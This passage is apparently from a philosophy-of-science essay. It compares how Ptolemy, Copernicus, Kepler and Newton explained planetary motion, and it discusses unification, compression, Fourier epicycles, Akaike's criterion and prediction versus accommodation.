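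How easily Ptolemy's model can be varied depends on what one tries to change. His numbers are hard to change, since doubling the offset for Mars would ruin his predictions. But if Mars had always turned back when it was 90° from the Sun, he could have started the epicycle at a different angle and left the rest of the *Almagest* as it was. Copernicus could not have adjusted his system to fit. The blog post *Epicycles*, which draws on Deutsch's earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, makes the related complaint that fitted circles leave us having to explain the circles instead of the observations.

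Contributors to the online forum LessWrong talk about *gears-level* models. In a box of meshed gears, anyone who sees how one gear turns can work out how the others must turn. One test suggested on the forum is whether someone who forgot part of a model could work it out from the rest. A Ptolemaic astronomer who forgot the period of Jupiter's epicycle would have to return to observations or copy it from another planet, while a Copernican would know that it has to be a year. A Newtonian who forgot the period of Mars could work it out from the planet's distance from the Sun.

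But Kepler could have done the same with his third law, which he had found by matching numbers. A model can therefore pass this test without containing anything like a mechanism. Both tests help catch explanations that would have fitted whatever happened, but neither has an exact measure. How hard a theory is to vary depends on which alternatives people can think of.

### Intelligible to whom?

The accounts so far concern the relation between a theory and the world. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt also considers the scientists who use the theory. He calls a theory intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone familiar with Newton's theory can see that a planet closer to the Sun must move faster, because the Sun pulls it harder and it would otherwise fall inward. De Regt holds that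 scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a consistent theory that is intelligible to them and fits the evidence.

An astronomer trained on the *Almagest* could see just as easily that a planet on the inner side of its epicycle will move backward. Ptolemy's theory was therefore intelligible to its users, and De Regt accepts that intelligibility changes over time. Huygens found attraction across empty space absurd, but physicists who grew up with Newton's theory reasoned with it comfortably.

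Earlier philosophers had noticed the same pattern. Friedman describes N. R. Hanson's idea that a successful theory begins as a "black box" for calculating, becomes a more respectable grey box as its predictions succeed, and ends as a "glass box" that sets the standard of what is comprehensible. Toulmin thought that each period has its own ideals of natural order, which scientists think need no explanation. One of Copernicus's ideals was uniform motion in a circle, so he could take the curve of an orbit for granted, but Newton needed a cause for it because his ideal was uniform motion in a straight line.

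Friedman accepted much of this as history but wanted an objective sense of understanding, in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided it. Understanding may be a psychological state without being a matter of taste. He compared it with rational belief, since a belief that is rational on given evidence is rational for anyone who has that evidence.

De Regt's criterion describes something astronomers needed. Many accepted Kepler's ellipse but avoided the area law because it was awkward to use. However, the criterion cannot settle whether Ptolemy or Copernicus was right about Mars, because a competent user of either theory could anticipate the planet's backward motion.

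### Does understanding require truth?

Catherine Elgin thinks that false theories can give real understanding. One of her examples, in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), is Copernicus. He held that the Earth moves round the Sun in a circle, which is false, but his theory was still a great advance in understanding over Ptolemy's. Kepler's ellipse was a further advance, though it is not exactly true either. If only truths could give understanding, we could not describe this progress as growth in understanding. Elgin also argues that scientists use some falsehoods on purpose. For example, a physicist who treats the Sun and Mars as points leaves out their size to show that it hardly affects the orbit.

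Jonathan Kvanvig and others reply that a person can understand something despite some peripheral errors, as long as the central claims are true. On this view, Copernicus understood why Mars appears to reverse direction, because he was right that a moving Earth overtakes it, and his error about the exact shape of the orbits is peripheral. Ptolemy did not understand it, because he attributed the reversal to Mars's motion instead of Earth's.

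This seems right about Copernicus and Ptolemy, but Newton is harder to place. If his central claim is that a force pulls Mars towards the Sun, he did not understand the orbit, because general relativity contradicts that claim. He did understand it if his central claim is that the orbit depends in a certain way on the Sun's mass and the planet's distance, which is very nearly true. The second choice seems better, because general relativity preserves those dependences as a close approximation. But it brings the two sides close together, since Elgin asks that a falsehood be near enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, and her opponents would have to count "very nearly true" as true.

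### Compression

A short description of a long list of data is a *compression* of it. Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in *Understanding as Compression* (2018) that understanding consists in compression. On his account, people understand something to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a representation shorter than that information.

Queloz and Beckmann agree that the two go together but deny that they are the same. They measure the length of a description in two parts,

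L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down a model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model. The model compresses the data if the total is smaller than the length of the data alone.

The more accurately a model predicts a set of observations, the fewer bits it takes to record its errors. Suppose someone wants to record the position of Mars along the zodiac every night for ten years, to the nearest arcminute. A circle contains 21,600 arcminutes, so each position takes log₂ 21,600 ≈ 14.4 bits and the whole list takes about 52,600 bits. With a model that is never wrong by more than 10′, they need to record only the model and its errors. Each error has 21 possible values and takes 4.4 bits, so the total is about 16,000 bits plus the length of the model. If the model is never wrong by more than 2′, the errors take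 about 8,500 bits.

A stenographer could also compress Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand. This would use regularities in Brahe's writing, not the regularities in planetary motion that Kepler found, so it would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next week. Queloz and Beckmann therefore identify understanding with having the mental model, and treat compression as a by-product. On their account, the deeper someone's understanding, the shorter and more accurate the model and the wider the range of data it covers. Newton's laws do better than Kepler's by this standard because they also apply to moons, comets, tides and falling stones. Freeborn's account of neural networks likewise requires an internal model that tracks real regularities.

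Shorter principles are not always better. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of a single operation, "not both". But "A or B" then becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and ordinary reasoning becomes almost unreadable. The reduction in L(M) is offset by an increase in L(D|M). However, the formula leaves out the labour of calculation. Newton's laws and a few starting values give a very short description of the path of Halley's comet, but Clairaut's team needed six months to calculate the path from them.

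Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people prize simple principles when a complicated model might predict just as well. They think this is partly because human memory is limited and partly because simple principles meet social needs. We depend on doctors, pilots and teachers whose past performance we have mostly not seen, so we test them by asking for an explanation. Someone who can state a few principles can show competence quickly and pass it on to others. They argue that where accuracy is the only goal, as with large climate models and neural networks, we should expect *opaque understanding*, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

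This is plausible, though the argument rests on what the concept of understanding is useful for, not on experiments. They acknowledge that simple models are also less likely to fit noise, so people working alone would have some reason to prefer them.

Compression alone doesn't distinguish the cases that Toulmin wanted to separate. The Babylonian rule "8 years minus 4 days" compresses the movements of Venus very efficiently, and Ptolemy needed only a handful of numbers per planet. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that these models capture the structure of what an observer on Earth sees, not of the solar system that produces it. That is a good reply, but applying it requires knowing which structure belongs to the system itself. The best test of that seems to be Woodward's, which asks how one thing would change if another did.

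### Verdicts on the three answers

Few of these philosophers discussed all three astronomers, so most of the verdicts in the table come from applying their criteria to the question of why Mars turns back at opposition.

| What an explanation or understanding requires | Ptolemy | Copernicus | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from true laws (Hempel and Oppenheim) | No | No | Only a potential explanation, since the laws are not exactly true |
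| Unification (Friedman, Kitcher) | Slightly: similar models, but a separate link to the Sun for each planet | Yes: one moving Earth replaces the separate links | Yes, and together with comets, tides and falling stones |
| Tracing causal processes (Salmon) | No | Partly: real motions without their causes | No, if taken literally |
| Correct answers about interventions (Woodward) | No | Yes, for changes to the Earth's motion | Yes, also for changes to masses and forces |
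| Being hard to vary (Deutsch) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seeing consequences without full calculation (De Regt) | Yes, for trained astronomers | Yes | Yes, once physicists were used to attraction |
| Being near enough to the truth (Elgin) | A little | More | More still |
| True central claims (Kvanvig) | No | Yes | Depends on whether the force is a central claim |
| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | Yes | Yes, by about as much for the angles | Yes, over the widest range of data |
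| A model of the subject's structure (Queloz and Beckmann) | Mostly of how the sky looks from the Earth | Of how the planets are arranged | Of what their motions depend on |

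## Could enough epicycles have fitted any orbit?

Ptolemy's model was easy to vary in some ways, but the mathematical result that enough epicycles can fit any orbit applies to a much looser theory than his. Many people say that Ptolemy himself could have fitted any orbit this way. Simon Singh's *How Ptolemy's theory of epicycles can explain anything* makes this claim, and correctly adds that epicycles can trace an outline of Homer Simpson.

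Hanson's *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960) set out this mathematics to correct historians who blamed the failure of Ptolemy's astronomy on weak mathematical tools. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* traces the connection back to the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli in 1874.

### A sum of rotating arrows

Ptolemy's simplest model of Mars adds two rotating arrows. Hanson's general version adds any number:

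z(t) = c₁ exp(iω₁t) + c₂ exp(iω₂t) + … + cₙ exp(iωₙt)

Here z(t) is the planet's position at time t, written as a complex number x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. The expression exp(iθ) means cos θ + i sin θ, an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction θ. Each ω is the rate at which one arrow turns, negative if clockwise. Each c sets an arrow's length and starting direction. In Ptolemy's model, the lengths are 60 and 39.5, and the rates are 0.524° and 0.986° a day.

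If the planet's path repeats after a time T, it is enough to use arrows that make a whole number of turns in that time, forward or backward, plus one that stays still and shifts the centre. The sum is then a *Fourier series*, named after Joseph Fourier, who used such series in 1807 to study the flow of heat. The arrow that turns k times in each period has

cₖ = the average of z(t) exp(−2πikt/T) over one period

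Multiplying by exp(−2πikt/T) turns the whole picture backward k times over the period T. The arrow that was turning forward k times now stands still. Every other arrow still makes a nonzero whole number of turns and averages to zero, so the average of the whole sum is the arrow we wanted.

Wieting (1998), in *Complex Numbers*, suggests calling Fourier's result the "Spinning Circles Theorem". In Hanson's version, the path must be continuous, closed and of finite length. Then, for any error above zero, some finite number of arrows will stay that close to the planet at every moment.

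### A square orbit

Hanson reports that several historians and philosophers were incredulous when he showed them a square orbit made from circles. For a planet that goes round a square at constant speed, the sum is

exp(iθ) + (1/9) exp(−3iθ) + (1/25) exp(5iθ) + (1/49) exp(−7iθ) + …

where θ grows steadily by 360° per circuit. The deferent has a radius of 1, and the first epicycle has a radius of 1/9 and turns three times as fast in the opposite direction. At θ = 0 the epicycle's arrow points outward and puts the planet 1.11 from the centre, near a corner. At θ = 45° it points inward and puts the planet 0.89 from the centre, near the middle of a side. The distances for the exact square are 1.23 and 0.87.

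More circles sharpen the corners. With ten epicycles, the planet is always within about 0.02 of its place on the square. Carman (2010), in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, drew a square with ten epicycles and Homer Simpson's face with 10,000. Any finite number of circles leaves the corners slightly rounded, but Hanson points out that any visible line has some width, so a finite number is enough for any square we can see.

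### Kepler's ellipse as a set of circles

An ellipse is much easier. Let a be the planet's average distance from the Sun, e the eccentricity, and M an angle that grows evenly with time, starting when the planet is closest to the Sun. If we ignore terms in e² and beyond, the planet's position relative to the Sun is

a [exp(iM) − 3e/2 + (e/2) exp(2iM)]

This is a circle of radius a, with its centre shifted from the Sun by 3ae/2, plus a small epicycle that turns twice as fast. The planet's distance from the Sun is a(1 − e) when M is 0 and a(1 + e) when M is 180°, which are the nearest and farthest distances on the ellipse.

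Copernicus used this arrangement to replace the equant, including the three-to-one ratio between the shift and the epicycle's radius. It gives almost the same directions as the equant, so for Mars it also misses the ellipse by up to 7.4′. The terms in e² correct this error. They shrink the deferent slightly and add two more epicycles:

(3e²/8) exp(3iM) and (e²/8) exp(−iM)

The table gives the sizes for Mars, with a set to Ptolemy's 60 units.

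| Part | Size | Turns per orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the centre | 8.4 | 0 |
| Deferent | 59.7 | 1 |
| First epicycle | 2.8 | 2 |
| Second epicycle | 0.19 | 3 |
| Third epicycle | 0.06 | 1, backward |

With all five parts, the error in the direction of Mars from the Sun falls to about 2′, roughly the limit of Brahe's accuracy. Gearhart (1985) likewise concludes in *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* that fairly simple extensions, such as using the real Sun and adding one or two epicycles, could have matched Brahe's observations in both longitude and latitude. Astronomers of the time had the mathematics to do this. Hanson was therefore right that the limits of circles did not force anyone to abandon them, and Kepler could have kept them if matching the data had been his only aim.

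Most of these circles are needed to match the planet's timing, not the shape of its path. Fabricius pointed out to Kepler that one deferent and one tiny epicycle, turning in opposite directions, draw an exact ellipse. For Mars, the epicycle's radius would be 0.13 on the same scale. But a planet that obeys the area law speeds up and slows down, so the two circles would have to turn at varying rates. Circles that turn at constant rates can match the motion exactly only if there are infinitely many of them.

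### Any path, or only Ptolemy's

Suppose someone claims that Mars moves on a combination of circles but leaves the number of circles to be specified later. No record of Mars's positions could prove this wrong, because the theorem guarantees a good fit whatever Mars does. A good fit to past data is therefore no evidence for the claim.

The guarantee is even less informative if the data are only directions, as Ptolemy's were. One could invent almost any distances for Mars, combine them with the recorded directions, and find circles that reproduce the resulting path. One set of circles could keep Mars at a nearly constant distance from the Earth and another could bring it closer than the Moon, yet both would match every recorded direction.

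Ptolemy's own model was very different. It had only five numbers to set for Mars, and no choice of those numbers gives a square.

Carman separates two claims that people treat as one. The first is that some system of circles can produce each planet's path. No observation can refute this claim, though before Fourier a mathematician might have found a path that circles could not produce. The second claim is Ptolemy's whole theory, which includes rules for setting the circles. One rule for the outer planets is that the number of trips round the zodiac plus the number of retrograde periods must equal the number of years. Carman imagines a planet that has the average speed of Mars but turns back twice as often. In 79 years it would make 42 trips and 74 retrogrades, which add up to 116 rather than 79, so it would break the rule.

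Carman thinks Ptolemy would probably have dropped the rule for such a planet and kept the rest. Ptolemy could also always have kept his circles by adding more. Carman proves that, for any chosen set of circles, one can subtract their motion from the observed path and use Fourier's theorem to find more circles for what is left. But the theory Ptolemy published would still have been refuted. His successors added hardly any circles for more than a thousand years, so it seems fairer to judge them by that theory than by what unlimited epicycles could have done.

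Counting circles is also a poor way to measure how flexible a model is. The equant needs infinitely many circles if it is written as a sum of steady circular motions, but a single number sets all their relative sizes. For Mars, that number is Ptolemy's offset of 0.1. The eccentricity does the same for the ellipse. In a free Fourier series, each new circle adds two numbers to fit, its size and its starting direction, and statisticians have ways of penalising a model for these extra parameters.

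*Teaching and Fourier Series*, a post on the cosmology blog telescoper.blog, accepts epicycles as a valid way to write an elliptical orbit, but prefers the formula for the ellipse because it is more compact and reflects a deeper physical understanding. The formula is more compact, but it describes exactly the same motion as the full series, so the deeper understanding must come from somewhere else.

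### Fitting a path and forecasting it

The theorem is about representing a known path. To calculate cₖ, one needs the planet's position throughout a whole period. If the path then repeats, the forecast is only that the planet will repeat its earlier motion. The Babylonians forecast Mars this way with their 79-year rule, without using circles.

In a Fourier series with a period of 79 years, Ptolemy's deferent for Mars is the arrow that turns 42 times and his epicycle is the arrow that turns 79 times. Someone who relied on the theorem alone, without knowing these rates, would need 79 years of observations to find them.

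A shorter record can lead to a very bad forecast. An astronomer could fit ten years of Mars's motion round the Sun with a series that repeats every ten years, and the fit could be excellent except near the two ends of the record. But Mars goes round the Sun 5.32 times in ten years, so when the series starts again, Mars is about 114° ahead of the position the series gives.

A forecaster who knows the rates in advance, as Ptolemy did, avoids this problem. Hanson's theorem also covers some paths that never exactly repeat because the arrows' periods have no common multiple, but the forecaster still has to know the periods.

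*A primer on Fourier Series* (Dipierro, Pfefferlé and Valdinoci, 2025) treats ancient epicycles and tide prediction as two applications of the same mathematics. Tide tables combine physics and curve fitting, because the rates of their terms come from the motions of the Moon and Sun, while the sizes of the terms are fitted to past records at each port.

### Modern planetary theories as sums of terms

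Hanson wrote that the ancient technique is "not dispensable even today". Astronomers still write planetary motions as long sums of periodic terms, but they derive the terms from the theory of gravity.

The arrangement Copernicus used is a simple example. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (Sugon, Bragais and McNamara, 2008) starts with a planet on a circular orbit, moves it slightly off the circle, and uses Newton's law to work out how it would then move. To a first approximation, the law allows only a fixed shift of the centre and an epicycle that turns twice as fast as the deferent, with the shift three times the epicycle's radius. Copernicus needed this ratio to imitate the equant, but in Newton's theory it follows from the inverse-square law.

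Modern theories apply the same idea to all the planets at once. A theory completed in Paris in 2013 uses 309,140 terms for Mars, or 1,880 without the smallest. Some of the terms grow or shrink with time. Fitting a series this long term by term would take hundreds of thousands of numbers from observation. The Paris astronomers instead needed six starting numbers for each planet and the masses of the bodies. They calculated the terms from the laws of gravity, with corrections for relativity.

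They set the starting numbers to match the planets' motions between 1890 and 2000, as given by a step-by-step calculation that others had fitted to observations. Yet their theory also contains the slow cycle of Jupiter and Saturn that Laplace explained. The rate of this cycle is five times Saturn's rate minus twice Jupiter's:

5 × 12.221° − 2 × 30.349° ≈ 0.407° a year

One cycle therefore takes about 880 years. The 110 years of data cover only an eighth of it, so someone fitting free circles to them could easily mistake the cycle for a steady drift. With the theory of gravity, we can calculate the cycle's period and size, and also how the size would change under other conditions. If Jupiter had half its mass, for example, this cycle would displace Saturn by about half as much.

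Sums of circles also cannot exactly describe every motion that Newton's law allows. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* recounts Henri Poincaré's proof that the series astronomers had derived from gravity do not in general converge, so adding more terms does not always bring the sum closer to the true motion. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov showed that many motions are still exact sums of steady rotations, provided the bodies disturb one another weakly enough. Other motions under gravity are not, and over long times they can move far from any such sum.

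Mars, the planet that gave Kepler his eight-arcminute discrepancy, is still difficult to model. In *Analytical theories of the motion of the planets*, Bretagnon aimed for an accuracy of about 0.00002″ and reached it for Mercury, Venus and the Earth, but not for Mars, because many asteroids with uncertain masses disturb its orbit. Someone could fit free circles to Mars's motion without knowing the asteroids' masses, but would learn nothing about those masses from the fit.

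## What success on unseen data shows, according to statistics

A sum of circles fitted to ten years of Mars's motion can match that record closely and still predict the planet's motion badly immediately afterward. Statisticians face the same problem whenever they choose between formulas. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate, from the old data alone, how well a fitted formula will predict new data. Philosophers took up the result in the 1990s, partly because it seemed to give astronomers a reason other than taste to prefer Copernicus.

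### Overfitting and Akaike's correction

Suppose a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at about noon is off by a few minutes each time. The hypothesis that it will keep cycling through exactly these three times fits perfectly, but it is a poor basis for predicting when the bus will come next. Norton uses this example in *The Material Theory of Induction* to explain *overfitting*, which is adjusting a model to chance variations in particular data as well as to the pattern behind them. A model with more parameters can fit more of these variations, so it tends to fit old data better whether or not it will predict new data better.

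Akaike's correction is very simple. Take the version of a model that fits best, and let L be the probability it gives to the recorded data. The model's score is

log L − k

where log L is the natural logarithm of L, known as the log-likelihood, and k is the number of parameters. On average, this score equals the log-likelihood that the fitted model will achieve on a new set of data of the same size from the same source. Higher is better.

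For example, suppose a straight line, which has 2 parameters, reaches a log-likelihood of −20, and a fifth-degree polynomial, which has 6, reaches −18.5. Their scores are

−20 − 2 = −22 for the line

−18.5 − 6 = −24.5 for the polynomial

The polynomial makes the recorded data about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as probable as the line does. It would have to make them about 55 times (e⁴) as probable to make up for its four extra parameters, so we should expect the line to predict better.

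Each parameter costs one unit because the modeller uses the same data twice, once to set the parameter and once to judge the fit. Suppose someone measures a length n times, with a standard error of σ, and takes the average. The average fits those n measurements better than the true length does. The squared errors add up to (n − 1)σ² on average, but for n new measurements they add up to (n + 1)σ². If the errors follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood falls by the sum of the squared errors divided by 2σ², so between the old data and the new it drops by

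[(n + 1)σ² − (n − 1)σ²] / 2σ² = 1

Each further parameter adds another 1.

Two models can have nearly equal scores. Norton imagines a random sample of 100 people, 57 of them female, from a population that may be exactly half female. Replacing 50% with a fitted 57% raises the log-likelihood by 0.98, but the score subtracts 1 for the added parameter, so the 50% model scores higher by 0.02. With 58 females, the fitted model would score higher. Myrvold and Harper point out that the score itself varies from sample to sample, possibly by much more than the difference between two models. Choosing by the score is therefore a good policy for someone who makes many such choices, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular choice is right.

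Akaike had to assume that the new data come from the same process as the old, and that repeated estimates of each parameter would follow a bell curve. Norton emphasizes that Akaike did not have to assume that nature is simple. Only philosophers looking for a principle of simplicity would read the −k as a reward for it. Simple models do well here because flexible ones also fit the noise.

### Did Copernicus have fewer parameters?

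Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, apply Akaike's theorem to the history of science. A unified theory uses the same parameters for several bodies of data. A theory that treats each body of data separately has more parameters to fit, so it is more likely to fit noise. Copernicus used one orbit of the Earth where a Ptolemaic astronomer needed a yearly circle for every planet, so his theory should predict better.

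With plain circles, Copernicus's theory needs 17 numbers, and a Ptolemaic theory that fits every circle independently needs 27. The ten extra numbers would be justified only if they made the recorded positions at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. The planets' yearly circles do match the Sun's motion, so fitting them independently would mostly fit errors of observation. But the theory Ptolemy published also tied these circles to the Sun and needed only 17 numbers, so the argument gives Copernicus no advantage over it.

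Norton thinks Forster and Sober overreached for a different reason. Akaike solved the problem of finding a true relation behind random noise, and the difference between Copernicus and Ptolemy was not a matter of noise. The record supports this, because when the tables for Mars failed by 4° and 5° in 1593, Brahe could measure positions to a few arcminutes, so random errors in his sightings were far too small to explain the failure. The tables failed because astronomers had built wrong numbers and speeds into them. Since moving the centre from the Earth to the Sun changes no angle, even perfect records of the angles could not have shown which centre was right.

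In *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, Forster (2006) finds a different kind of advantage for Copernicus. In a Sun-centred system, the apparent motion of each planet provides a separate measurement of how the Earth and Sun move relative to each other, and these measurements agree. Forster regards this agreement as evidence, whereas Kuhn saw only an appeal to aesthetic sense. Forster accepts that the same evidence supports Brahe's system.

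### Agreement that the score leaves out

Forster also came to doubt that Akaike's score could explain why Kepler's laws were better than Copernicus's circles. Nobody has proved that the conditions of the theorem hold for planetary models. Even if they do, the penalty for an extra epicycle stays the same as astronomers collect more observations, while the improvement in fit keeps growing. The planets depart slightly from Kepler's ellipses because they pull on one another, so with enough precise observations, a model with many epicycles would score better than Kepler's laws.

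That verdict would be right about next year's positions, but it would leave out Kepler's third law, under which the ratio of distance cubed to period squared is equal for all the planets. The law relates the parameters that the first two laws introduce and adds none to the individual orbits. An astronomer who scores each orbit by how well it fits gets the same result whether these ratios agree or not.

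Myrvold and Harper had already made a similar complaint. They compared the third law with a formula that has no physical basis,

T = a + bR + cR² + dR³ + eR⁴

where T is a planet's period and R its distance from the Sun. With suitable coefficients, this can come closer to the six planets Kepler knew than his own law does. If all future data consist of more measurements of those six planets, the formula will predict them better. Akaike's theorem covers only such repetitions of the same experiment, so it offers no protection against absurd results at other distances.

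One protection is *cross-validation*. We set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and test it on the part set aside, then repeat this with other parts. Statisticians usually set aside single observations or random batches, but Forster suggests leaving out a whole planet. If we choose the five coefficients so that the formula matches Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars and Jupiter exactly, it gives Saturn a period of about 53 years. Kepler's third law gives 29.5 years, and the true period is 29.4 years.

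Newton had a further reason to trust his law at distances where no planet orbits. The coefficients a to e only describe a curve, whereas in Newton's theory each planet's period and distance measure the strength of the Sun's pull, and the six measurements agree. The orbits themselves also hardly rotate, which is independent evidence of how the pull weakens with distance. Someone could invent a law of force that matched Newton's at the six planets and varied wildly in between, but it would lose this agreement without any advantage. Myrvold and Harper conclude that astronomers could reasonably dismiss such laws long before Halley's comet returned.

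This seems right, and it's the clearest case of evidence for Newton that a score for fit wouldn't reflect. Myrvold and Harper take it to show that scientific inference goes beyond statistics. Forster is more optimistic about statistics, because the value for the Sun's pull calculated from each planet predicts the values calculated from the others, and ordinary statistical tests can measure how well. They may disagree less than they seem to, since a statistician can test whether the values agree but needs a theory like Newton's to know which quantities ought to agree.

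### A false model can predict best

Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, asks what a good score gives us reason to believe. Two large fields of corn surely do not have exactly the same average height, so a model in which the averages are equal is almost certainly false, while a model that allows them to differ must be true. Suppose samples from the fields average 62 and 64 inches. The true model predicts 62 inches for one field and 64 for the other, and the false model predicts 63 for both. The false model can still predict better. If heights have a standard deviation of 6 inches and each sample contains 18 plants, it will give smaller squared errors on average whenever the true averages differ by less than 2 inches, because estimating two averages separately from such small samples then adds more error than treating them as equal.

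Astronomers could use Brahe's observations to tell an ellipse from an off-centre circle only for Mars, so they could have used a circle for Venus, which is the wrong shape, without losing accuracy.

Akaike's theorem therefore gives scientists a reason to use a simple theory, which is not the same as a reason to believe it. Sober's slogan is "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". We may choose the equal-heights model only because it is useful and still think its forecast of 63 inches is closer to the truth than its rival's pair of forecasts.

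Norton replies that Akaike's derivation does aim at finding the true law, since it assumes that this law is among the candidates. The corn example counts against this, because the equal-heights model may deserve the better score even though everyone knows it is false. But Norton is right that accurate prediction is sometimes not the goal. An archaeologist who has mapped all the bone fragments at a site has no more to predict, and may still want to know whether they came from one source or two. Similarly, anyone who asks whether the Earth moves wants an answer to that question, which more accurate predictions may not provide.

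Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, defend simplicity as a route to the truth instead. If a scientist adopts a cubic law too early and the data look straight for long enough, the scientist will have to go back to a line, and may then have to move to a quadratic and then a cubic as slight bends appear. Someone who started with the line and moved only when the data required it would have changed theories one fewer time. This argument does not assume that nature is simple. It concerns only how often we change our minds on the way to the truth, so it does not show that today's simplest theory is probably true.

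### Facts that carry information about each other

A stronger argument for believing Copernicus comes from Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and raise or lower them according to how probable each hypothesis made the evidence. For Myrvold, a theory unifies two facts if someone who accepts the theory can learn about one of them from the other. The information that a fact p gives about a fact q, in bits, is

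I(q, p) = log₂ [Pr(q, given p) / Pr(q)]

If p is irrelevant to q, the information between them is zero. Myrvold proves that the support a theory gets from two facts together is the sum of the support it gets from each alone, plus the amount by which the theory increases the information between them.

Mars goes round the zodiac in 1.88 years and starts moving backward through it every 2.14 years. The second number follows from the first on Copernicus's theory, but is independent of it on a Ptolemaic theory that leaves the period of the epicycle open. Suppose an astronomer who had measured neither thought the second was equally likely to have any of 64 values. Once the first is known, the second has a probability of 1 on Copernicus's theory and 1/64 on the open Ptolemaic theory. The two facts together are then 64 times as probable on Copernicus's theory, a gain of 6 bits. If we assume the same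 for Jupiter and Saturn, the advantage grows to 64³, or about 262,000. The 64 is only illustrative, but any reasonable figure gives a large advantage.

Ptolemy's actual theory gains just as much, since he tied the epicycles to the Sun. Myrvold answers that nobody had reason to expect this tie before seeing the data. The tied theory is one of many possible Ptolemaic theories, so at the start we should give it only a small share of our total belief in them. If the 64 values were equally likely, that share would be 1/64, which cancels the later gain. Myrvold can therefore explain why Copernicus's theory is better supported than Ptolemy's even though both need 17 numbers.

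The weak point is the size of that share. The fifteenth-century astronomer Georg Peurbach kept the Earth at the centre but called the Sun "the common mirror and measure" of the planets' motions. Someone who thought on physical grounds that the Sun ought to regulate the planets would have expected the tie and need not accept a share as low as 1/64. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly object more generally that Bayesian arguments for simplicity are circular, because they assume from the start that simpler possibilities are more probable. This objection doesn't apply to Myrvold's comparison with the open theory, where Copernicus gains 64-fold whatever the starting probabilities, but it has some force against the comparison with Ptolemy's own theory.

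Myrvold also accepts that someone could start with so little belief in a moving Earth that even this evidence would not convince them. Brahe was such a person, though he admitted that the planets' motions favoured Copernicus. Brahe's own system makes the same facts informative about each other, so it gains the same bits of support.

### Does it matter which came first?

Einstein knew about Mercury's 43″ before he finished his theory, but nobody knew of a planet beyond Uranus when Le Verrier worked out where one should be. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences matter. In this debate, a theory *predicts* a fact if its author did not use the fact in building it, and *accommodates* the fact if the author did. *Predictivism* is the view that predicted facts support a theory more strongly. Leibniz and Whewell were predictivists. John Stuart Mill argued against Whewell that successful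 predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) records. One argument for their side is that the logical relation between a theory and a fact does not depend on when anyone learned the fact.

*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) describes a scientist who secretly collects data, adjusts a theory to fit them, and then announces the result as a prediction. Most people would think this scientist had cheated. But if Mill and Keynes are right, the scientist lied about something that has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

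In the best-known recent answer, *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a fault only if the scientist does not guard against overfitting. In one of their examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 cm, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 cm wide. She has accommodated her evidence, and there is nothing wrong with her conclusion. Outsiders often can't tell how carefully a theorist balanced fit against simplicity. But a theorist who overfitted will probably predict badly, so a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist did not overfit. Where we can check the balance directly, for example with Akaike's score, a successful prediction adds nothing further.

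This explains several of the astronomical cases well. Ptolemy's extra mechanism for Mercury fitted bad data, an example of accommodation at its worst. General relativity had no number that Einstein could adjust to produce 43″, so on this view it hardly matters that he knew the answer. But he had already tried the same test on an earlier version of the theory. If he used the 43″ to decide which version to keep, he was fitting the theory to the data in a way that counting parameters would not reveal.

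Douglas and Magnus accept the answer but think it covers only one step in science, from scattered data to the pattern behind them, such as the width of a desk or the path of a planet. Going from patterns to a theory that explains them involves other risks. When Clairaut forecast the return of Halley's comet, his success showed that he had not overfitted three old dates, and also that the law he had taken from the planets held for a comet far beyond Saturn. Douglas and Magnus conclude that prediction is valuable as a sign of several virtues, and that no single one explains all its uses.

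Accommodation also has an advantage, according to Dellsén (2025). *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* argues that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated if they came before the theory, since nobody could have altered them to fit it. A published prediction gives people a reason to find the predicted result. After Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, called Vulcan, several observers reported seeing it, though they were probably mistaken rather than dishonest.

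### Accuracy as the standard

The statistician Leo Breiman wanted to judge models mainly by how well they predict data the modeller has set aside. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he divided statisticians into two groups. The larger group assumes a fairly simple formula for how nature turns causes into effects, fits its parameters, and draws conclusions about nature from them. The smaller group, which included Breiman, treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts its output.

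Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula are about the formula, and tell us little about nature if the formula predicts badly. He also pointed out that different models often fit the same data about equally well but give different accounts of what matters. The three systems that Kepler judged equivalent are an example. In predicting which hepatitis patients would survive, a standard formula was wrong for 17.4% of patients, while Breiman's method, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong for 12.3%. He thought the more accurate model was also the better guide to which symptoms were important, so he was still trying to learn about the mechanism.

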